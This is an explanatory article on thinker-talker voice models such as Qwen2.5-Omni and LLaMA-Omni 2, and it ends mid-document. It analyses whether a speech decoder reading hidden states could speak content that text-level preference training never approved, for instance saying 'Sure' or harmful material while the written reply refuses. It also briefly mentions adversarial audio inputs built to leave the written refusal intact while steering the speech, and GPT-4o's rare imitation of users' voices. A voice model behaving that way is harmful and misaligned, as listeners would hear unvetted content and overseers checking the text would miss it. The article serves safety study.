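# Thinker-talker voice models and preference training of the text module

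## How a voice model speaks the text it writes

A voice model is an AI system that listens to speech and answers in speech. Many such models split the work between two networks. The first, a language model, takes in what the user said and writes the reply as text. The second turns that text into sound, usually starting before the sentence is complete. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, named them the Thinker and the Talker, and other groups have adopted the names.

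Developers also train these models on what they should and should not say, for example to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Most of that training works on the text, and it would largely cover the voice too if the Talker only read the text aloud correctly. But in many designs the Talker also receives the Thinker's internal computations, which contain more than the written words. Could the voice then say something that the text training never approved?

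### Tokens, hidden states and codecs

A language model reads and writes text tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen2.5-Omni's vocabulary has 151,643 regular entries. The model looks up a token embedding for each token. This embedding is a fixed vector of numbers that carries no more information than the token itself, so the word "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

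The layers of the network then combine these vectors into a hidden state at each position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that in ordinary left-to-right models, the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. The two hidden states at "bank" therefore differ because the sentences before them differ. The model uses the latest hidden state to compute a probability for each entry in the vocabulary, draws one entry as the next token, appends it and repeats. Each draw discards much of the information in the hidden state, because it reduces a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers to a single vocabulary entry.

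A language-model-style network needs tokens to generate sound, as it does for text, and a neural codec produces them. According to the survey *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025), an encoder compresses a short slice of sound into a vector, a quantizer replaces that vector with an entry from a learned table (a codebook), and a decoder rebuilds the waveform. That entry's number is the audio token. One table is too coarse for good sound, so many codecs use several in a row, each encoding the error left by the previous one. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which one frame of these tokens covers 80 milliseconds.

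The amount of information these tokens can carry depends on the number of frames per second, codebooks per frame and entries per codebook, which *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) lists for existing codecs. A hypothetical codec with 12.5 frames a second and eight codebooks of 1,024 entries would produce 100 tokens a second at 10 bits each, or 1,000 bits a second. A person speaks about three words a second, or perhaps four text tokens, and a token from Qwen2.5-Omni's vocabulary carries at most about 17 bits, so the text accounts for roughly 70 bits a second. The remaining bits can describe pitch, pace, voice, breath and room noise, which the text doesn't determine.

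The Talker generates the audio tokens, and engineers call whatever it reads while doing so its conditioning. In the simplest arrangement it reads only the text. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mini-Omni-Reasoner*, write that arrangement as a function with one argument, z = Talker(t), where t is a token of the written reply and z the audio tokens for it. Other designs add hidden states. Since a hidden state rarely has the right form for the Talker's input, a small network called a projector maps it into the Talker's input space. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes one such design, in which the input at each step is a sum:

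$$u = e_{\text{text}} + r$$

Here $e_{\text{text}}$ is the embedding of the text token and $r$ is the projected hidden state. The embedding identifies the word, and the hidden state can add context, including hints about the tone of words the Thinker has yet to write.

### What preference training changes

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on judgements about its output. Preference training raises the probability of outputs judged better and lowers that of outputs judged worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a widely used version, DPO for short, which needs only pairs of outputs and a label for the better one in each pair. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

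$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_w}{q_w} - \beta \log \frac{p_l}{q_l}\right)\right]$$

Each pair consists of a better output $y_w$ and a worse output $y_l$ for the same prompt. The model in training assigns them the probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$. A frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this training, assigns them $q_w$ and $q_l$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs.

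In a made-up example with $\beta$ at 0.1, the model and its copy start with the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training then multiplies the better output's probability by 2.7 and divides the worse one's by 2.7, the quantity in the inner brackets rises from 0 to about 0.2 and the loss falls to about 0.60. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round change its weights the most.

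Reinforcement learning with a reward has the same goal but takes more steps. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues set out to replace, developers first fit a separate reward model that scores any output. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, and it doesn't generate or score answers during training. But reinforcement learning is convenient for speech because the reward can be a simple rule, such as a count of mispronounced words.

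The DPO formula doesn't define what makes one output "better" than another, so a preference can concern either content or speech. A content preference is a judgement about what the model says. For example, if the prompt asks how to make a nerve agent, $y_w$ might be a refusal and $y_l$ a set of instructions. A speech preference is a judgement about how the reply sounds, so $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two recordings of the same text, and $y_w$ is the clearer one.

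Preference training can also be applied to speech. Qwen Team trained the Talker of Qwen2.5-Omni with the same DPO loss, on pairs of speech clips ranked by misplaced pauses and by word error rate (WER), the share of words that differ between the intended text and a transcript of the audio. This training aims at clear, stable speech and has no bearing on whether the words are acceptable. A Talker that read out the nerve agent instructions without a slip would get a perfect score on both measures.

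The newest model in the family is a less clear case. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a final stage in which the developers tune the Thinker to human preferences and then train the Talker by reinforcement learning, with reward signals from the tuned Thinker. Qwen Team do not specify what those signals measure. If they include judgements about content, some content training does reach the Talker. The signals more likely reflect preferences about speech, because the speech results that Qwen Team report concern word errors, pronunciation, voice similarity, style control and naturalness.

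### When the text screens off the request

Write $x$ for the user's input, $t$ for the written reply and $s$ for the speech. If the Talker reads only $t$, then

$$p(s \mid x, t) = p(s \mid t)$$

Given the text, the speech is independent of the input. If one person asks how to make a nerve agent, another asks how to break into a neighbor's email, and both get the written reply "I can't help with that," the Talker receives the same conditioning in both cases. The recordings may still differ because the Talker draws its audio tokens at random, but a listener couldn't use those differences to tell which request each recording answered.

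If the Talker also reads the hidden states $h(x,t)$, which depend on both the input and the text, the speech follows $p(s \mid t, h(x,t))$. The Talker then receives different conditioning for the two refusals, and information about $x$ can get into $s$ without appearing in $t$. Most uses of this channel are welcome, such as a gentler tone after a distressed question. A Talker that reads the user's audio directly opens a similar channel.

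Hidden states can carry a lot of information about the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard left-to-right language models, two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last position. The hidden state is a real-analytic function of the model's weights (a strong form of smoothness), so the weights for which two given prompts produce the same state form a set of measure zero. Random initialization misses that set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it. The researchers found no collisions in billions of tests on six language models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states at all its positions. So even when a model writes a five-word refusal that reveals little about the question, the hidden states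 behind it can identify the question word for word.

The theorem covers prompts made of text tokens, but a voice model's input often arrives as continuous vectors computed from sound. A projector may also discard much of what a hidden state contains. Even if the user's request survives in $h(x,t)$, training a Talker only to voice $t$ does little to teach it to extract that request and speak about it. A model's architecture shows whether a leak is possible, but finding out whether one happens takes an experiment.

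### A bound on harmful speech

Harmful speech can occur together with harmful text or together with harmless text. Speech and text cannot both be harmful more often than the text is harmful, which gives a simple bound:

$$P(\text{speech harmful}) \le P(\text{text harmful}) + P(\text{speech harmful and text harmless})$$

Content training on the text pushes down the first term on the right. Nothing in its objective pushes down the second.

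In another invented example, the Thinker writes harmful text in 10% of conversations before training, and in another 0.2% the text is harmless but the speech is harmful, so the bound is 10.2%. Content training then cuts harmful text a hundredfold, to 0.1%, while the second term stays at 0.2%, and the bound falls to 0.3%. Two thirds of what remains comes from the term that the training does not address. Another tenfold cut in harmful text would lower the bound only to 0.21%, and even eliminating harmful text would leave it at 0.2%.

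Refusal training may also change the second term. When it succeeds, the reply to a harmful request changes from harmful to harmless. These are the conversations in which $h(x,t)$ reflects something dangerous that $t$ leaves out. If one conversation in ten contained such a request, and a leaky Talker voiced harmful content in one refusal out of 500, refusal training would add about 0.02 percentage points to the second term but reduce the first by nearly ten percentage points, so it would still be well worth doing.

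A measurement in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) suggests that refusals mostly carry over to speech, at least in a model that, unlike a thinker-talker model, uses a single network for both text and audio. Its answers counted as "not unsafe" at a rate of 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio, and OpenAI concluded that its safety training on text had transferred to audio. However, the gap of 0.02 doesn't estimate the second term, because the audio score comes from spoken versions of the test prompts, and this change of input may account for some or all of the difference. OpenAI also graded a transcript of the audio, so the score reflects only the words in the recording.

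### Why training the text leaves the Talker's weights alone

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The Thinker has weights $\theta$ and the Talker has weights $\phi$. A loss on text tokens depends on the probabilities that the Thinker gives to those tokens, which the Talker doesn't help compute. Changing $\phi$ therefore doesn't change the loss, so the gradient for every Talker weight is zero and the training step leaves $\phi$ unchanged. This holds when the Talker has its own weights. If one network produces both text and audio from shared weights, training on text directly changes the weights that produce speech.

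Even a separate Talker may behave differently after the Thinker is trained, because its input changes. The hidden states depend on $\theta$, so a Thinker with new weights computes a new $h(x,t)$ for the same input and the same reply. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duopra*, found that this shift can make the speech less intelligible, and they retrained the projector to fix it. Content training could in principle make the voice safer in the same way, if the hidden states of a refusal came to hold less of the request in a form the Talker can use. It could as easily have no such effect, since a loss on the text doesn't reward one outcome over the other. The shift doesn't affect a Talker that reads only text, because its conditioning for a given $t$ stays the same.

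Because hidden states are continuous, a loss on the audio tokens can also send a gradient back through the projector and into the Thinker, unless the developers block it. An ordinary gradient cannot pass through a sampled text token, because the token is a discrete choice. If text tokens are the only link between the two networks, training the Thinker on judgements about the sound requires something like reinforcement learning.

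### Three ways for speech to leave the text

Content that the text never approved may consist of different words, of a different manner or voice, or of sound with no written counterpart.

Differences in wording between the text and the speech are the easiest to check. If the text reads "Do not take both tablets" and the voice drops "not", a transcript shows the error. But word error rate (WER) is a crude guide to how much such an error matters. Dropping "not" counts as one wrong word in five, the same as dropping "both". WER also counts any mistakes by the speech recognizer as the Talker's.

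A voice model can speak the right words in the wrong manner or voice, and a check on the text can't detect this. A sincere apology can come out as mockery, or a familiar assistant can sound like someone else. During tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI observed rare cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In response, the company added a separate classifier that checks the audio output and blocks it when the speaker does not match the chosen preset voice. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

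Some sounds have no written counterpart, such as background noise, music and sound effects. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade to its advanced voice mode* quotes a warning from OpenAI about rare hallucinations that produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. The warning shows that a speech generator can produce material that nobody wrote, which a transcript may miss or turn into stray words. ChatGPT's voice feature has since moved to a newer model, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* describes, so the warning can't be used to judge the current product.

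None of these departures requires hidden states. The independence of $s$ from $x$ given $t$ means that the request can influence the speech only through the text, but the speech can still differ from the text. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose Talker receives the reply itself as text. Its designers set out to reduce faults such as skipped words, incorrect pronunciations and ambiguous numbers, which they attribute to a mismatch between the rates at which text and speech are tokenized.

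Error rates have fallen but are not zero. On SEED, a test in which the model reads given sentences in a voice copied from a short sample, Qwen2.5-Omni had a word error rate of 2.33% in English and 6.54% on a set of hard sentences. For Qwen3.8-Omni, the rates were 0.89% (about one wrong word in 110) and 5.29%.

For safety, the source of an error matters as much as its frequency. A Talker that reads only text can draw only on $t$ and its own weights. Dropping or blurring a word can reverse a medical instruction, but it will hardly ever turn a refusal into a working recipe. A Talker that reads hidden states can also draw on the user's request, and perhaps on traces of candidate answers that the Thinker did not write. A low WER cannot distinguish the two cases. A sharper test is to hold the written reply fixed, change the request behind it, and check whether the speech changes.

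## Qwen2.5-Omni: a speech decoder that reads hidden states

Qwen2.5-Omni accepts text, images, audio and video and answers in text and speech together. Qwen Team released its weights and code in 2025, so outsiders can check what passes from the Thinker to the Talker. The Talker receives the words of the reply, the Thinker's hidden states at those words, and the hidden states for everything before them, including the user's request. Because the Talker receives so much besides the text of the reply, its speech follows that text mainly as a result of training.

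### From the request to the sound

Suppose a user asks aloud for something the model should refuse, and the model replies, "Sorry, I can't help with that." An encoder first turns the user's speech into vectors. The Thinker processes these vectors together with the system prompt and any earlier turns. The last of its 28 layers outputs a hidden state of 3,584 numbers at each position. The Thinker uses the state at the last position to sample "Sorry", then uses the new state at "Sorry" to sample the comma.

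The Talker can start once it has the first token, "Sorry". It takes in that token's embedding and hidden state, and draws an audio token from a single codebook of about 8,200 entries. At the next step it takes in that audio token together with the embedding and hidden state for the comma, and draws another. Qwen Team call this a dual-track design, an idea they took from Mini-Omni, an earlier model in which one network produces both text and audio. *SHANKS* (2025), a paper about a voice model that thinks while the user is still talking, also describes Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker as sending every token it generates, with its hidden state, to the Talker, which turns them into speech.

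Each step takes in one text token and produces one audio token, but speech needs far more audio tokens than text tokens. With a hypothetical codec of 40 audio tokens a second, a reply of 20 text tokens would take about five seconds to say and need 200 audio tokens. The Talker would have received the whole reply after 20 steps, half a second into the recording. For the remaining steps it would receive an end-of-text marker and then padding, and it would have to track which words it had already spoken. If it lost track, it could skip or repeat a word that it had received correctly. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* describes a different schedule, in which the speech decoder alternates between five text inputs and 15 audio tokens.

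When the Talker samples an end marker, one network turns the audio tokens into a spectrogram (a map of the sound's frequencies over time) and another turns the spectrogram into a waveform. In the released code, these networks take the audio tokens and the settings for the chosen voice as input, but nothing from the Thinker. The Thinker's hidden states can therefore affect the recording only through the audio tokens the Talker samples.

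### Which hidden states the Talker reads

The code passes on the output of the Thinker's final layer, after a last normalization step. The Thinker multiplies this same vector by its output matrix to get the probabilities for the next token. Write $t_k$ for the $k$-th token of the reply, $h_k$ for the final hidden state at that token and $s_{k-1}$ for the previous audio token. The Talker's input at step $k$ is then

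$$u_k = P\big(e(t_k) + h_k + a(s_{k-1})\big)$$

where $e$ and $a$ look up the embeddings of text and audio tokens, and $P$ is the projector, a single linear layer. The sum comes before the projection, so the word and its context reach the Talker already mixed.

The Thinker samples token $t_k$ from the hidden state $h_{k-1}$, then reads $t_k$ to compute $h_k$. The hidden state passed along with a token is therefore the one used to predict the next token. The Thinker samples the first token of the reply from $h_0$, the state at the end of the prompt.

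The Talker gets $h_0$ too. Before the reply begins, the code gives it the sum of the embedding and hidden state for each position in the prompt. Qwen Team describe this as sharing the Thinker's context history. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering a text prompt needs the hidden states at all of the prompt's positions, and the Talker receives a projection of all of them. If the user typed the request, the Talker hardly needs to infer it, because the sums include the embeddings of the user's words. A start marker, which also sets the voice, separates the prompt from the reply. The Talker has to learn in training to speak only what follows that marker.

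A restriction on the released model suggests that this context affects the sound. Users who want speech must supply a fixed system prompt that introduces the model as a virtual human, or the audio may not work as expected. Qwen Team do not explain what goes wrong without it. A plausible cause is that a different system prompt gives the Talker hidden states unlike those it was trained on, although the Thinker may also write different text.

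The code also has two other small ways, unrelated to leaks, in which the speech can differ from the text. The Thinker stops after sampling its last token, so that token never gets a hidden state and the code leaves it out of the Talker's input. The token is usually an end marker, but if the reply reaches the default limit of 1,024 tokens, it can be part of a word. The Talker stops at its own default limit of 4,096 audio tokens, even if some of the text remains unspoken.

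### Why the Talker gets both inputs

Qwen Team gives the Talker hidden states to help it produce the right tone. Speech starts before the sentence is complete, so its pitch and pace have to be set before the ending is available. For example, "Sorry" can begin a refusal or a request to repeat the question, and the two sound different from the first syllable. The hidden state at "Sorry" reflects which continuation is more likely, so the Talker can use a suitable tone early.

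Experiments on other speech models support the idea that hidden states hold this kind of information. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) examines models that process speech and text tokens in one network. Its methods include the logit lens, which applies a model's output matrix to a hidden state to show which words it makes most likely, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. The current word was the easiest to recover, but the next word and the final answer to a question were also decodable across models and methods. However, researchers train a probe specifically to extract such information, and a Talker has no such training.

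It also matters which layer the Talker reads. In those models, the middle layers work mostly in text and the last few return to speech because the network has to produce speech. Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker produces text, so its final layer is most directly tied to the choice of the next word. A Talker that reads this layer can easily recover the Thinker's ranking of candidate words.

The case for using hidden states to convey tone is strongest at the start of a reply. After that, the Talker has usually received text well ahead of the word it is speaking and can infer much of the tone from it. Hidden states remain useful for information missing from the text, such as distress in the user's voice.

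The Talker also receives the sampled token's embedding, which identifies the exact word the Thinker wrote. According to Qwen Team, the Thinker's hidden states mainly reflect similarity of meaning, so words that sound nothing alike, such as "sofa" and "couch", can have very similar states. A Talker that received only hidden states might say one when the text had the other.

Qwen Team later stopped feeding the text's hidden states to the Talker, and the Talker in Qwen3.5-Omni takes its context from earlier text and multimodal representations. Other work still has the speech decoder read the text's hidden states, for instance *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*.

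### "Sorry" or "Sure"

Suppose that after a borderline request, the Thinker's state $h_0$ gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 and "Sure" 0.3, and the Thinker samples "Sorry". A speech decoder that reads only text would receive the same input if "Sorry" had been certain. The Talker also receives $h_0$, which determines those probabilities.

Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker receives $h_0$ as well. The Thinker's output matrix has a row of weights $w$ for each vocabulary entry, and the probability of an entry is proportional to $\exp(w \cdot h_0)$. So

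$$(w_{\text{Sorry}} - w_{\text{Sure}}) \cdot h_0 = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

If "Sorry" had a probability of 0.99 and "Sure" 0.01, the result would be about 4.6. So one weighted sum of the numbers in $h_0$ is enough to distinguish a close choice from a clear one, and a linear projector can compute weighted sums. The code adds the embedding of the prompt's last token to $h_0$, but that token belongs to the fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn, so it only shifts the result by a constant.

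The Talker could use this surplus to say "Sorry" with some hesitation, which might even sound natural, or to say "Sure", which would contradict the written reply. A full harmful answer would take much more, because $h_0$ ranks candidates for only one position and the tokens that follow belong to the refusal. To continue from "Sure" to a working recipe, the Talker would have to ignore all those tokens and compose the recipe from whatever knowledge its own weights and the hidden states contain.

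### Preference training for the Talker, not the Thinker

In its account of Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen Team describes preference training only for the Talker. The only training it describes for the Thinker after pretraining is instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

Instruction fine-tuning can still teach a model to refuse if some of the example answers are refusals. The Qwen Team lists dialogues in text, with images, with audio and with mixtures of these, but does not say how many contain refusals. Fine-tuning on these examples raises the probability of each example answer and lowers that of other answers only because probabilities sum to one, whereas preference training penalizes a particular bad answer in each pair.

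The Talker's training has three stages. In the first, speech continuation, the Talker predicts the next audio token of spoken replies from a large set of dialogues. This teaches it to go through the text in order and to vary rhythm, emotion and accent with the context. The second stage is the DPO on word errors and pauses. The third, speaker fine-tuning, gives the Talker particular voices and makes it sound more natural.

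Qwen Team designed the two modules so that developers can train them together, but does not say whether the Thinker's weights stay fixed during the Talker's DPO. If the weights aren't fixed, judgements about pronunciation may also slightly change the network that writes the text.

### How matched recordings keep the voice to the word

In speech continuation, the recording normally matches the text. If the text has "Sorry", so does the recording, whether the Thinker's state gave the word a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. Once the Talker has the token, the runner-up token doesn't help it predict which word comes next in the recording, though it may help it predict how the speaker says that word.

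The training loss penalizes a Talker that uses the runner-up. If it gave the sound of "Sure" a probability of 0.3 in the example above, its loss on that word would be $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$. If it followed the token, the loss would be close to zero. Training therefore pushes strongly against frequent substitutions but less as they become rare, since a Talker that said "Sure" once in a thousand times would have a loss of only about 0.001.

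The argument assumes that recordings match their text, but some do not. The Qwen Team acknowledges that its speech data contains wrong labels and pronunciation errors, and it attributes hallucinations in the Talker's speech to them. Such errors can lead the Talker to rely on the hidden state more than on the token.

Suppose that the only two possible words are "Sorry" and "Sure", and that 1% of the transcripts swap them. A transcript has "Sorry", but the Thinker's state gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 and "Sure" 0.99. Either the speaker said the unlikely word and the transcript is right, or the speaker said the likely word and the transcript is wrong:

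$$0.01 \times 0.99 \quad \text{against} \quad 0.99 \times 0.01$$

The two are equally probable. A Talker that predicted such recordings as well as possible would say "Sure" half the time, even though it was reading "Sorry". With the original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the same calculation gives "Sure" a probability of only about 0.4%.

Real transcription errors are less regular than those in the calculation. They tend to confuse words that sound alike, and the rest of the sentence often shows which word was right. Still, the calculation suggests that a hidden-state Talker is most likely to change a word when the Thinker has sampled a token that its hidden state made very unlikely. A firmly trained refusal avoids this problem because the Thinker gives "Sorry" a high probability. Content training on the text may therefore protect the voice in a second way, by bringing the hidden state into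 agreement with the refusal. A refusal sampled despite a low probability would have less protection.

### What the Talker's DPO stage improved

The Qwen Team added the DPO stage to make speech more stable after training on this noisy data. The table gives word error rates on SEED just before and after DPO.

| SEED test set | Before DPO | After DPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.70% | 1.42% | 16% |
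| English | 2.72% | 2.33% | 14% |
| Hard sentences | 7.97% | 6.54% | 18% |

The improvement is consistent but moderate. On the hard sentences, the Talker went from about one wrong word in 13 to one in 15.

DPO needs different clips of the same reply, which the Talker can produce by random sampling. The example code in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used library for running AI models, turns sampling off for the Thinker and leaves it on for the Talker, so the text stays the same from run to run while the speech can vary.

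Rewarding a low word error rate makes the speech match the text more closely because the two clips in a pair share the same reply and context. If the text is "I can't share that", one clip may match it exactly while the other says "I can share that", an error rate of 25%. DPO then raises the probability of the exact clip relative to the other. Clips in which the hidden states change the words tend to be rejected, so this training discourages that kind of leak even though nobody judged the content.

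The same reward would also remove a spoken refusal that wasn't in the text. If the text were "I can share that" but the voice said "can't", DPO would train the voice to say "can".

DPO can also correct only faults that appear in its preference pairs. Suppose the Talker voices something forbidden in one clip out of 10,000, and the developers generate four clips for each of 1,000 replies. The chance that at least one of the 4,000 clips contains the fault is about one in three. The chance is lower if the fault occurs only after dangerous requests and the training dialogues contain few of them.

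The SEED results can't address this gap. SEED has the model read out ordinary sentences, so the context contains no dangerous request for the Talker to pick up, and the Thinker has nothing to refuse. The test also doesn't include adversarial inputs, such as a recording that an attacker has tuned to leave the written refusal intact while pushing the hidden states towards something else. The Talker could make fewer mistakes on every SEED sentence and still respond to such a recording in a way that its training never covered.

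## LLaMA-Omni 2 and Freeze-Omni: measuring what hidden states add

Qwen2.5-Omni's word error rates describe its Talker as a whole, so they don't show how much the hidden states contribute. Researchers can measure this with an ablation, in which they remove one input, retrain the model and compare the results. *LLaMA-Omni 2* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *Freeze-Omni* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) report comparisons of this kind. Both attach a speech decoder to an existing text model. LLaMA-Omni 2 is a family of voice models built on Qwen2.5, and Freeze-Omni is a single model built on the older Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Neither comparison fully isolates the hidden states or tests whether the hidden states ever change what a reply means.

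### Which weights change

LLaMA-Omni 2 and Freeze-Omni both started from text models that already followed instructions. Any tendency those models had learned to refuse harmful requests was stored in their weights, so later training could alter it, depending on which weights changed.

| Model | Training step | What the step trains | Text model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni 2 | Speech to text | Speech adapter and text model | All weights change |
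| LLaMA-Omni 2 | Text to speech | Speech decoder, reading text only | Not involved |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 | Speech to speech | Gate and speech decoder | Frozen |
| Freeze-Omni | Speech input | Speech encoder and adapter, then a prompt embedding | Frozen |
| Freeze-Omni | Speech output | Codec and speech decoder, then a module that reads hidden states | Frozen |

LLaMA-Omni 2 freezes its text model only for the last stage of training. Before that, Fang and colleagues train all the text model's weights for three passes over 200,000 dialogues written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the freeze preserves the fine-tuned model rather than the original Qwen2.5. Fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Fang and colleagues measure question answering and instruction following, but they don't compare how often the model refuses before and after fine-tuning.

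Freeze-Omni leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so they retain all of the earlier content training. The prompt embedding in the table is a set of trained vectors placed before each spoken question. It works like a written instruction and can change the model's replies without changing its weights.

### How the gate mixes text and hidden states

Qwen2.5-Omni adds the token embedding and the hidden state, whereas LLaMA-Omni 2 learns how much of each to use. For the $i$-th token of the reply, a small network turns the hidden state into a vector $a_i$, and the speech decoder looks up the token's embedding $e_i$, which has the same length. The gate then computes

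$$g_i = \sigma\big(W_g\,[a_i ; e_i] + b_g\big)$$

$$c_i = g_i \odot a_i + (1 - g_i) \odot e_i$$

Here $[a_i ; e_i]$ is the two vectors placed end to end, $W_g$ and $b_g$ are learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of $g_i$ lies between 0 and 1. If one entry is 0.2, and the matching entries of $a_i$ and $e_i$ are 3 and 1, the decoder receives 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 for that entry. The gate can weight the hidden state more heavily in some entries and the token more heavily in others.

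The gate is trained to produce whatever mixture best predicts the recording's audio tokens, not to act as a safety filter. Its values never reach zero, so some of the hidden state always gets through. Even a low value doesn't limit the hidden state's influence, because the network that produces $a_i$ can output larger numbers to compensate.

The hidden states also differ from Qwen2.5-Omni's in two ways. First, LLaMA-Omni 2 pairs each token with the state from which the text model chose it, rather than the state that follows it, so the decoder also receives information about how the model ranked the alternatives. Second, the decoder receives states only for the reply, not the prompt, so the user's request can affect the voice only to the extent that the reply's states still reflect it.

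### LLaMA-Omni 2 without its gate

Fang and colleagues ran their ablation on the 7-billion-parameter model. They used 199 instructions that didn't involve math or code from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of requests for testing assistants. They converted the instructions to speech, transcribed the spoken replies with the recognizer Whisper-large-v3, and compared each transcript with the written reply. GPT-4o also rated the transcribed replies from 1 to 5.

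| What the speech decoder reads | WER | GPT-4o score |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states and text embeddings, mixed by the gate | 3.26% | 4.15 |
| Hidden states and text embeddings, simply added | 4.89% | 4.02 |
| Hidden states only | 6.83% | 3.88 |

The full model got one word in 31 wrong. Replacing the gate with a sum raised this error rate by half, and removing the text embeddings as well raised it to about one word in 15.

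In this test, the text model always wrote its most likely word, so in principle the hidden state alone determined the word. The decoder still made twice as many errors without the embedding. One likely reason is that it had to learn how to get from a hidden state to a word. In training, the written word also came from the dialogue data and was not always the text model's top choice. If the text model had sampled its words, a decoder without the embeddings would probably have done even worse, because the hidden state would not have determined which word was sampled.

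The table has no row for a decoder that reads only text, so the ablation shows the value of the gate and the text embeddings but not of the hidden states. Fang and colleagues had such a decoder after the text-to-speech step, but they do not report its error rate.

Fang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that text-to-speech training matters a great deal, since WER rose to 10.34% without it. Changing how many text tokens the decoder reads before producing each batch of audio had a smaller effect, with WER between 3.26% and 4.37%. The gate's advantage of 1.63 points over a simple sum is larger than that range, but they report only one figure per variant, without a margin of error.

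### Freeze-Omni's text-only comparison

Wang, Li and colleagues report results for a decoder that takes only text as input. They trained it on about 3,000 hours of synthetic speech, then froze it and added a module that processes the text model's hidden states and passes the result to the decoder as extra context. They compared the two versions by having each speak 1,000 replies and measuring the character error rate, which is like WER but counts characters instead of words.

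They repeated the test with two extra layers for processing the text embeddings. The ranges below cover five sampling settings, in which the decoder chose each audio token from the one to five most likely candidates.

| Decoder | Text only | Text and hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.64–5.27% | 3.53–3.90% |
| With two extra layers for text | 2.75–3.11% | 1.69–2.19% |

The version with hidden states made fewer errors in every setting, 21–26% fewer with the basic decoder and 30–39% fewer with the larger one. This is better evidence that reading hidden states helps the voice follow the text than LLaMA-Omni 2's ablation is, but the two versions differ in more than their input. The added module has its own layers, and Wang, Li and colleagues trained it on new data. They used replies written by the text model because these differ in style from the text the decoder had learned to read. A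 fairer control would train the same module on the same replies but feed it token embeddings instead of hidden states.

That control matters because the two extra layers reduced errors more than the hidden-state module did, even though they added no hidden states. Some of the module's benefit may likewise come from its size or its training data.

Hidden states could still add something of their own. *Speak While You Think* (2023) describes an earlier system that used a language model's embeddings to compensate for words the model had not yet written. Freeze-Omni needs this less because it passes text to the decoder one sentence at a time.

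### Empathy Omni's ablation

Hidden states might help more with tone than with wording. *Empathy Omni* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that responds to emotion in the user's voice. Its speech decoder has a gate much like LLaMA-Omni 2's. The decoder also takes an emotion trajectory as input. For each token of its reply, the text model predicts a vector of 768 numbers that sets the emotion of the speech.

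The researchers tested the model on 1,000 emotional queries, with and without the fusion module that combines these inputs.

| Measure | Full model | Without fusion module |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 5.61% | 6.42% |
| Emotion score from GPT-4o (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.15 |
| Emotion rating from listeners | 4.23 | 3.85 |

GPT-4o judged a transcript and an emotion label from a separate recognizer, without hearing the speech. The ratings from 25 native speakers are therefore a useful check, and they also fell.

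Removing the module takes away the emotion trajectory's control as well as the gated mixture of hidden states and text embeddings, so the ablation does not isolate the effect of hidden states. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report from listening that speech sounded flat without the trajectory and that removing the text embeddings caused pronunciation errors. Losing the trajectory may therefore explain much of the drop in the emotion score. But the text model computes the trajectory from its hidden states, so those states also affect the voice through the trajectory.

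### Is it hard to keep text and speech matched?

*STITCH* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice model that reasons silently while it talks. The researchers chose a single network for text and speech, partly because thinker-talker models need careful tuning to keep the two matched, a point for which they cite *Towards Efficient Speech-Text Jointly Decoding within One Speech Language Model* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

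Wu and colleagues make that observation, but they didn't train a thinker-talker model. Their controlled experiments compare ways for one network to produce both text and audio tokens, with the released LLaMA-Omni 2 models only as an outside reference. On spoken factual questions, the LLaMA-Omni 2 models had a WER of 5.46–5.69%, while Wu and colleagues' smaller and larger main models had 4.37% and 2.97%. However, the main models were also trained on two additional question-answering datasets. Without that data, the smaller one had a WER of 5.72%, no better than LLaMA-Omni 2, and the larger one 4.43%. At least part of the gap therefore comes from the data rather than the thinker-talker design. LLaMA-Omni 2's own results give the observation stronger support, since its WER rose to 10.34% without reading practice.

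### From wrong words to changed meanings

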